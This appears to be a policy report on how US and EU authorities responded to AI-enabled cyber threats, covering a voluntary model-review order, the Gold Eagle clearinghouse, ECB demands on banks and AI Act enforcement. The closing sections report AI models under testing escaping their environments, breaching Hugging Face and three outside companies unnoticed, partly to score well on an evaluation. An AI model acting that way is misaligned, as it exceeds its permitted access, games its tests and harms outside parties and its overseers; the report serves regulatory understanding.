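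The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part and gives officials no power to delay a model that worries them. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only its own section and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Later in June the administration used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline, and did not relax the directive until weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer might reasonably cooperate with a voluntary review partly to avoid a similar directive.

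Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but notes that it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's tests. A later president or Congress would find it easier to require reviews because the testers and the threshold would already exist.

In August a White House official said the framework was complete and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train models to do well on them, and detailed tests might help attackers. The argument for keeping the number of participating companies secret is weaker, because without that number outsiders cannot tell whether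 the voluntary framework is being used.

### The draft Trump shelved in May

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May and had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the administration's former AI czar, David Sacks, lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump's public explanation was that he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to America's lead over China.

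The draft would have let developers give the government access up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days. Both versions ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. The lobbying therefore seems to have shortened a period that was already optional.

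The shorter period gives testers less time to discover what a model can do. AISI's experience in Britain suggests that time and computing power matter, since its scores were still rising when it reached its limits. But trusted partners such as banks and software makers receive a model only after the government's access period, so a 90-day period would have kept them from using it for defence for three months while competing models continued to appear.

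Critics of the final order disagreed about whether it did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to control much more than security. Sanders has the better argument on the text alone, because the order imposes no duties on developers. Thierer's objection is about informal pressure, and the export-control directive later that month makes it more plausible.

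### How Gold Eagle is meant to work

The White House announced the Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A clearinghouse is a central body that collects reports of vulnerabilities, ranks them and coordinates fixes. This helps because one flaw can be hidden in thousands of products. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives the example of Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial programs. After hackers compromised it in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software. AI also floods maintainers with duplicate reports, because many people can now scan the same code and find the same flaw.

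Official descriptions of Gold Eagle are brief, but together they suggest this sequence:

1. Participants coordinate their searches so that they don't waste effort scanning for the same flaws. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would also search with closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury itself had stopped using Claude in March.
2. Companies and researchers submit flaws they have found with AI. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped the government build the platform for receiving them.
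3. Software removes duplicate reports and helps confirm that each remaining flaw is real.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes. The official quoted in The Record said they would try to limit the risk to companies that have to install the fixes.
5. Gold Eagle passes the information to software makers, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In July its administrators were still building a system that could do this without leaks.

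The White House and CISA gave different accounts of how the second and third steps fit together. The institute at Carnegie Mellon already ran a reporting platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, or VINCE. The White House described VINCE as the place where reports come in, but CISA's fact sheet of 14 August placed Gold Eagle before it. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that Gold Eagle screens the reports, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE. CISA told people with non-AI reports to keep using VINCE directly.

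Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary at every step. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate companies, not to order them to fix flaws. Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) found that the government had not said whether software makers would commit to writing patches, or whether operators would commit to installing them. The government also had not explained how Gold Eagle would choose software to test, or how long participants would know about a flaw before everyone else.

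That last question matters to any bank outside the scheme. If some banks receive a warning or temporary protection while the flaw is still secret, the others remain exposed without knowing it.

### Who runs it and who protects the data

The order puts the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and CISA. Officials say the Treasury manages it. CISA helps run it and uses VINCE as its main tool for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw and the product's maker agree when to publish it. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA's director as a member of the clearinghouse, but the launch announcement gives the NSA no separate job in it. The NSA's clearest role under the order is deciding which AI models are covered.

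SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not specified who would oversee the clearinghouse's daily operations. Some security specialists object to putting the Treasury in charge at all. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, argues that coordination depends on trust. Researchers and software makers have built that trust over decades with Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports sent through VINCE, and they also work with CISA. The Treasury lacks those relationships and the experience. Its main qualification is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

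Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, would prefer to rebuild CISA. Congress had assigned this work to CISA before the administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. Officials say that CISA is involved and that Gold Eagle supplements existing programmes instead of replacing them. That response addresses the worry that Gold Eagle would push CISA aside, but not the agency's loss of staff.

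Staffing may be a more immediate problem than leadership. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". Moussouris doubts that the coordination centre has the money for enough analysts, and thinks reports could wait weeks or months for human review. Automation can remove duplicate reports, but somebody still has to persuade the software maker to act and agree a publication date.

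A database of serious unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects if one database held the flaws in all of them. Officials acknowledged the danger of leaks in July but have not publicly explained how they will protect the data. The concern became more pressing in the autumn after a breach of a Treasury system. Leaders of the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator assured House lawmakers that they were being "vigilant" (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The breach doesn't show that anyone took data from Gold Eagle, but banks may hesitate to send their most sensitive findings to a department whose own system was just breached.

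### Could reporting a flaw get a bank into trouble?

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A report creates a dated record that the bank knew about a flaw. If the bank takes three months to fix it and an attacker gets in first, customers could cite the record as proof of negligence, and an examiner could ask why the repair took so long. A cautious bank might therefore fix the flaw quietly and leave other users of the same software exposed.

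The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, with the government or one another. It also exempts the shared information from disclosure requirements and protects cooperating companies from antitrust claims. Its definition of a threat indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability, so an ordinary report to Gold Eagle seems to qualify. According to Wiley Rein, the law also offers some protection from regulatory enforcement.

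These protections cover sharing information about a flaw, and a bank would be taking a risk if it assumed they also excuse leaving the flaw unfixed. The bank still has its ordinary duty to secure customer information, and an examiner might find the same problem in a routine inspection. Wiley Rein advises companies unsure whether the law fully covers their part in Gold Eagle to consult lawyers and look for other protections, such as contract terms.

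The law is also close to expiring, as its current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Congress has let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the law no longer protects new activity, according to Bureaucracy Times. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

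Most of the resistance comes from Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He has blocked a long extension unless it includes a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. Daniel had not seen "too much change" among existing participants, but thought the uncertainty might be discouraging new ones. That could hurt Gold Eagle more than established networks, because it still has to recruit participants.

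The administration has come closest to answering the liability objection by asking Congress to renew the 2015 act. At the July launch, the senior official said Gold Eagle relied on the act and that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". This amounts to accepting that liability matters. The order offers banks no immunity, and probably only Congress could provide any. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported experts' view that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. One of its 16 policy options was long-term protection for companies that share.

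### Few results so far

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. No public count of flaws repaired through Gold Eagle seems to have appeared since. Moussouris recommended recording a baseline early, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

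The same specialists disagree about what Gold Eagle could achieve. Stamos sees no need for the government to step in, because the private sector is "doing a great job". IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have all started projects to coordinate repairs. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the government could still help by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials may know from intelligence which flaws foreign spies or criminal gangs want, so they can help software makers decide what to fix first. They could also publicise patches that users have written for software that its makers no longer support.

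Gold Eagle's plan to coordinate scanning looks weaker. Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting flaws directly to the maker, so Moussouris thinks a more realistic goal is to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Several practitioners told Muncaster that most organisations already know about more flaws than they can repair, and that better reports alone won't give them the staff to install fixes. Gold Eagle could still help by showing them the few urgent repairs, if its ranking is good and reaches them in time.

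### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a further set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord also covers existing systems. On 3 December the White House said six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

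These commitments concern how developers manage their own models, so they affect cyber risk only indirectly. An auditor could check whether a company's filters stop a model from writing exploits, or whether its test environments are secure, which would be useful after the escapes in July. The auditors' value will depend on what the January standards require them to examine and whether they can publish what they find. The commitments with set dates do not cover software makers or banks.

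Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills in Congress that had not become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

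## What have EU financial authorities asked of banks?

On 7 July 2026 the ECB told the euro area's largest banks to submit written plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-assisted attacks. It needed no new law because DORA, the EU's technology-risk law for financial firms, already applied to these banks. The ECB mostly asked them to do familiar work much faster.

### What DORA already required

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks in BaFin's focus 2026* (2026). As an EU regulation, it binds banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies without the need for national legislation. A firm must know which computer systems it runs, which of its services depend on them, and how it would protect and restore them. The board has final responsibility for this work and cannot delegate that responsibility to the technology department.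 Firms must also report serious incidents to their supervisors within set deadlines.

Firms must test their defences regularly. Larger firms selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers study how real criminals or spies would target each firm, then attack its live systems the same way.

A bank that rents computing from a cloud company remains responsible for the risk. DORA requires it to keep a register of its technology contracts, which helps supervisors notice when many banks depend on the same supplier. The ESRB cautions that the registers may miss open-source components and companies further down the supply chain, and that some firms don't have to keep one.

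The ECB enforces DORA at the large banks it supervises directly (about 111, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AskFuzz's *ECB summons banks over AI cybersecurity risks*). National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, enforce it at smaller banks, insurers and investment firms. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) coordinate the national authorities: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for investment firms and markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurers and pension funds.

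The ESAs also oversee technology suppliers that the EU has designated as critical to finance. They can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service, but that would be hard to do with a major cloud company that many banks rely on.

DORA does not specify how many days banks have to install a patch. This let supervisors raise their expectations in 2026 without amending the law, but banks could not tell from the law how quickly they had to patch.

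### Elderson's warnings in May

Central banks began questioning lenders in April, and the ECB then gave private guidance to the banks it supervises. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, made the expectations public in May.

Elderson's main message was that banks must act faster. According to AskFuzz, he said that the ECB had raised many of the same security problems with banks for years, and that they now had to move from "andante" to "presto". He warned that attackers could reverse-engineer a patch within 30 minutes. A break-in would take longer, because attackers would still have to write an exploit and get it into a particular bank, but the warning suggests that banks can no longer count on having weeks.

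Banks had complained that they could not defend themselves properly without Mythos, which no euro-area bank could use at the time. Elderson replied that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. The ECB told banks to assume that attackers would have comparable tools even if the banks did not. The Next Web concluded that monthly patching was no longer adequate and reported that supervisors would hold banks accountable for their contractors' security.

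Elderson has pressed for faster updates under DORA (Cygnus, 2026, *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*). In a conference speech, he also warned about Europe's reliance on outside providers of technology, energy and financial services (Digital Watch, *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*).

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, discussed the subject at the European Parliament in early July. According to Radiocor's *Bce*, she said that more than 85% of the banks the ECB supervises used AI tools. She wanted bank boards to take clear responsibility for cyber security, and pointed out that high profits gave banks room to invest in it.

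### Buch's letter of 7 July

Buch then wrote to the chief executive of every bank under the ECB's direct supervision. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) described AI-assisted attacks as a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool. In Buch's view, they greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks but did not create entirely new ones.

According to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), the recipients included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. These units therefore had to give the ECB a written plan, although no US federal supervisor had publicly asked their parent companies for one.

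Each plan had to cover six areas:

| Timescale | Area | Examples the ECB suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Exposed systems | List all technology, including open-source components; reduce and monitor whatever outsiders can reach from the internet |
| Short term | Vulnerabilities and patches | Scan the most important systems first; prepare staff for more frequent patches; agree faster repairs with suppliers |
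| Short term | Monitoring and detection | Watch access records and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in |
| Short term | Management, money and suppliers | Check whether budgets and staffing are sufficient; find out how ready suppliers are to patch quickly |
| Structural | Layered defences and old technology | Divide networks into sections; keep checking users and devices; replace systems that their makers no longer support |
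| Structural | Response and recovery | Rehearse attacks through zero-days or a failed cloud service; share information with other banks |

For every measure, the bank had to name the people responsible, provide resources and set a timetable. Buch offered the examples of specific actions "for consideration", so the bank did not have to adopt all of them. For instance, a bank could keep an old system if replacing it was not feasible and the bank added other protection.

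The structural measures rest on the assumption that attackers will get through a bank's outer defences. Dividing a network then limits how far they can go, and a rehearsed recovery limits how long customers lose service. In 2024, the ECB had already stress-tested how 109 banks would recover from a successful attack on their core databases. Buch told banks to fix "without delay" the weaknesses that this test and earlier inspections had revealed.

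Buch also accepted that banks could use AI to find flaws in their own systems, provided they assessed the tool first and had people supervise it. The letter refers banks to technical advice from the Five Eyes agencies and from governments including Australia, Canada and Singapore, instead of providing a manual of its own.

Buch also invited banks to consider whether their risk appetite, including their policies for new loans, still suited the changed threat. She did not explain the connection to lending in the letter, but presumably a borrower that loses its computer systems for weeks may struggle to repay.

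The letter sets no deadline for installing patches, whereas CISA's directive to US federal agencies set deadlines as short as three days. A single deadline would have been easier to enforce, but banks run very different systems, and some patches need more testing than others. The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* described regulators as "clear on the danger and vaguer on the fix".

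### Freeing staff for the work

The bank staff who would carry out the plans often also answered the ECB's other questions, so Buch moved the deadline for the annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. The ECB was also prepared to adjust inspections and other reviews case by case. It might let a bank postpone fixes that an earlier review had recommended, if they fell outside the six areas and would occupy the bank's technology-risk staff.

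This part of the letter probably helped banks more directly than another list of good practices would have. But it also meant supervisors would wait five more months for this year's answers to the questionnaire, which collects similar information from every bank each year. Until then, they would depend more on plans that each bank could write in its own way.

### What can happen to a bank with a weak plan

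The letter sets no fine. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that a bank that ignored the request would face no formal sanction, although the ECB might rank banks and put pressure on the slowest.

A Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff oversees each large bank. The team receives the bank's plan, discusses it with the bank and monitors progress. If the plan leaves out an important system or promises a repair years from now, the team can ask for a better one.

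If that fails, the ECB can use its ordinary powers as a bank supervisor. Its annual review of each bank helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold. A bank that cannot control its technology risk may also be breaching DORA, which is binding law with its own penalties.

Banks have an incentive to set modest targets, because these are easy to meet. The ECB's review across all banks should reduce this problem, since a bank that allows itself a month for an urgent repair will stand out if similar banks allow two days. Buch promised to share the conclusions with the banks, but did not promise to publish each bank's result.

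Supervisors' existing powers have not always worked quickly. In July 2026, Buch was still asking banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had found in 2024 or earlier.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The ESRB, whose members include the ECB, national central banks, supervisors and the European Commission, published a formal warning on the same day as Buch's letter. It had adopted the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) almost two weeks earlier, and the text already mentioned the ECB's October deadline, so the two bodies had evidently coordinated.

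The board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March, before the Mythos announcement. It raised the rating to "severe" in June (ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026)). The rating is the board's collective judgement and does not measure the probability of an attack.

The warning has a legal basis in the regulation that created the ESRB, but it does not oblige anyone to act. The ESRB calls it a warning "of a general nature". It chose not to issue a recommendation, a stronger instrument that requires recipients to act or explain why they have not. The ESRB asked authorities to take AI-assisted attacks into account in their supervision and to make sure that bank boards had planned and funded a response. It also committed to reassessing the danger every quarter.

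The warning extends beyond the banks that received Buch's letter. Sweden, for example, is outside the euro area, but its central bank and financial supervisor belong to the ESRB's General Board, according to Finansinspektionen's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*.

### Has the advantage moved to attackers?

The ESRB argues that AI helps both sides but will help attackers more in the short to medium term. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while a bank has to keep its services running, test changes, wait for suppliers and work around old systems designed with little attention to security. In its accompanying report, the ESRB acknowledges that regulation adds to the delay, because banks must follow set procedures for assessing and testing changes. It also warns that rushing untested patches can cause failures. It expects the models to help defenders more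 in the longer run.

The ESRB relies largely on developers' reports and AISI's tests, and acknowledges that there is little data on the models' real-world performance. It still says the models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". AISI had been more cautious about the same results, limiting its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. The evidence therefore supports a warning that banks have less time more strongly than it supports a claim that attackers can now defeat well-run banks.

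ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić still held the ESRB's view in November, saying that attackers had the advantage in the short term (quoted in Bonini 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale, la BCE*).

### Why weaker firms concern everyone else

The ESRB also expects AI to widen the gap between strong and weak financial firms. Some security costs, such as licences for defensive software, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, do not shrink in proportion to a firm's size, so a small bank spends a larger share of its income on the same protection. It may also be unable to find the specialists at all.

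Bowman's argument for flexibility in the United States was also based on differences in size. The ESRB instead suggests extending existing industry schemes so that smaller firms can share AI defences, because financial firms are connected and a weak one can endanger the rest. This looks more practical than expecting each firm to build its own, although firms that share a tool could also share its flaws. Foreign control over the strongest models adds to the inequality, since a government can decide which countries' firms may use them.

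The report behind the warning includes three invented scenarios to show how an attack might spread:

- Criminals steal from small banks, other lenders and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails, several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and customers move their savings to larger banks.
- A foreign intelligence service spends months inside large banks and financial authorities. Payments continue normally, but the spies pass on commercial secrets that help foreign competitors.
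- A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information. It then leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in.

The ESRB attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, so they are not forecasts. They show that damage can begin without a payment system failing. Cyprus Mail highlighted the ESRB's concern that people could withdraw money from companies or countries they saw as less secure. A small bank could face withdrawals because other small banks had been attacked, even if its own defences held.

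### Insurers, markets and technology suppliers

Buch's letter left out small banks, insurers, pension funds and stock exchanges. The three ESAs, which cover these firms as well as large banks, backed the ESRB's warning on 7 July (ESAs (2026)). In their first annual report on serious technology incidents under DORA, they had already encouraged firms to strengthen their defences.

A fuller joint statement followed on 31 July. In it, the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) divides the work into preventing attacks, detecting intrusions, and limiting the damage. It also advises firms to:

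- automate patches for high-risk systems, and try to extend this to backup and disaster-recovery systems, with a way to undo a patch that goes wrong;
- scan for flaws continuously, because an annual test leaves long gaps;
- keep source code and important settings confidential, since a model can search leaked code for weaknesses;
- prepare for several different systems failing at once, when many emergency plans assume that only one will fail;
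- protect backups from the attack that disables the main systems.

The annex with these examples states that it creates no additional requirements. It is also weaker than the ECB's letter because it does not include a request for firms to produce a plan. It is meant to get national supervisors to ask similar questions, and Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the ESAs want supervisors and firms to base their discussions on it. The statement invites national authorities to adopt expectations like the ECB's but does not require them to, so a German insurer and an Italian one could still face different degrees of pressure.

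ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, warned in April that AI was making cyber threats grow faster. ESMA has limited direct authority over markets, and national regulators still oversee cryptocurrency companies. The European Commission has proposed giving ESMA more power over these companies and over major cross-border trading venues (Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026)).

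The ESAs' most distinctive contribution concerns critical technology suppliers. By the end of July, the ESAs had asked relevant suppliers how they were identifying and reducing the new risks, and had used the answers to set priorities for 2027. They had also begun adding AI-related threats to their examination methods, and they expect to assess suppliers' preparedness in 2027. This work addresses a problem that no bank can solve alone, but the examinations will come at least nine months after the Mythos announcement.

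### BaFin's short inspections

In May, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, announced a new division to carry out short "IT spotlight" inspections of financial firms. Its president, Mark Branson, said these take far less time than full reviews, so inspectors can do more of them and respond sooner to new developments (The Star's *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026)). He called spending on cyber security "an urgent and essential investment" that the industry could afford.

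The law firm A&O Shearman linked the inspections to a wider reorganisation of BaFin from 1 July. The firm's *Bafin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision* told clients to expect more frequent and more focused audits.

Short inspections complement the ECB's method because an inspector can check whether a bank follows the patching process described in its plan, for example by picking a recent urgent patch and checking when the bank installed it. Visiting more firms also makes it harder for a small one to assume it won't be inspected. But a brief inspection covers only part of a firm and could miss an old system or forgotten supplier that gives an attacker a way in.

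### What the plans had shown by December

The ECB had not published any findings on the plans by 7 December, five weeks after the deadline. Buch said in a speech that day that the ECB was still reviewing them and would share its findings and examples of good practice with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) also says the review is continuing. Nobody outside the ECB can yet say how many plans were adequate, or whether banks are patching faster because of them.

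The ECB's separate annual review found weaknesses in cyber security and technology at 92% of banks, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The scores are more worrying than the 92% figure, because a weakness can be minor. They support the ECB's decision to start with known problems before asking banks to buy new AI tools.

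Critics thought the authorities were too slow. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against large technology companies that patch poorly.

The complaint about speed has some merit. Three months passed between the Mythos announcement and Buch's letter, and almost four more before the plans were due. Anthropic released the more capable Mythos 5.2 nine days after the deadline. But Elderson had told banks in May not to wait, and Buch asked them to take immediate measures while they prepared their plans. The ECB could still have shared provisional lessons in November, because advice on urgent patches becomes less useful while supervisors refine it.

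Buch told banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource, but a bank cannot repair a supplier's product. A large bank may be able to negotiate faster fixes in its contract, while a small one usually has to accept standard terms. The ESAs can examine suppliers designated as critical, but not every company whose software banks use.

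## What can the EU require of AI developers and software makers?

Two EU laws place duties on companies that make AI models and software. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk that their models help attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities in what they sell. Both laws are still taking effect. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act against these developers until 2 August 2026, and most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts on 11 December 2027.

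### Which AI models carry extra duties

The AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their own products. All developers of these models must document them, but only those whose models have "systemic risk" have duties concerning cyber attacks. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the Act's definition of systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, can significantly affect the EU market or public security, and can spread through the many products that use the model.

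Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

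The threshold is based on the size of the training run, not on hacking ability. It suits a model such as Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability emerged from general improvement in coding and reasoning, better than a smaller model trained specifically to write exploits. The Commission would have to find out about the smaller model and then designate it.

Foreign companies have to comply if they sell their AI in the EU (Euronews, 2026). The law doesn't mention AI agents, but the European Commission considers that the same rules apply to them because they usually contain a general-purpose model. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to the law firm HWG LLP (2025). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later, so they do not get the extra time.

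### What their developers have to do

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties:

| Duty | What it involves for cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test how well it can hack, including by trying to defeat its safeguards |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Limit what attackers could do with it, for example with filters or restricted access |
| Report serious incidents | Tell the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" what happened and how to correct it |
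| Secure the model | Protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and tampering |

The article is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. HWG notes that even a company that follows the Code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

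Signatories to the Code must examine four risks in every systemic-risk model. The Commission's list, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes cyber offence and loss of control. Under the Code, cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities or lowering the skill an attacker needs.

Before release, a signatory writes a framework stating which test results would trigger stronger precautions and who is responsible for them. It then tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Code suggests releasing a model in stages as one safeguard, much as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The company also sends the AI Office a report on the model, with any outside evaluations attached.

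Each developer defines acceptable risk for itself, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions. The AI Office can challenge a weak definition, but it has to understand the tests well enough to argue with the people who designed them.

The duty to secure the model is mainly about preventing theft of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Code asks signatories to guard against outside thieves, dishonest employees and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. It also specifies that reporting "without undue delay" means within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the signatory's model, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

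### The Commission's powers since August

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press points out. It can now do the following:

1. Demand information and documents from a developer.
2. Demand access to a model and evaluate it, using its own staff or independent experts.
3. Require the developer to reduce a risk.
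4. Tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

A developer that breaks the rules or ignores these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The 7% maximum mentioned in some press reports is for banned uses of AI. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it false or incomplete information, even if the conduct under investigation turns out to be legal.

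A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so officials may learn of a danger only after the model is in use. A recall is realistic if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office has few staff for this work, with 40 of its 140 employees working on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe. Strict enforcement also carries a political risk, since the leading developers are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat strict enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets.

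### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. In July, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to do well in an evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies unnoticed earlier in the year (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026)).

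The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's technical report, according to which an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Under the AI Act, the Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI took a known risk seriously enough, which is a separate question from whether it could have foreseen the first escape.

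According to officials in Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Around the end of August, the Commission then sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how customers use a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said officials had also asked whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

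In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the break-ins. According to Constantin's retelling of the Euronews story in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

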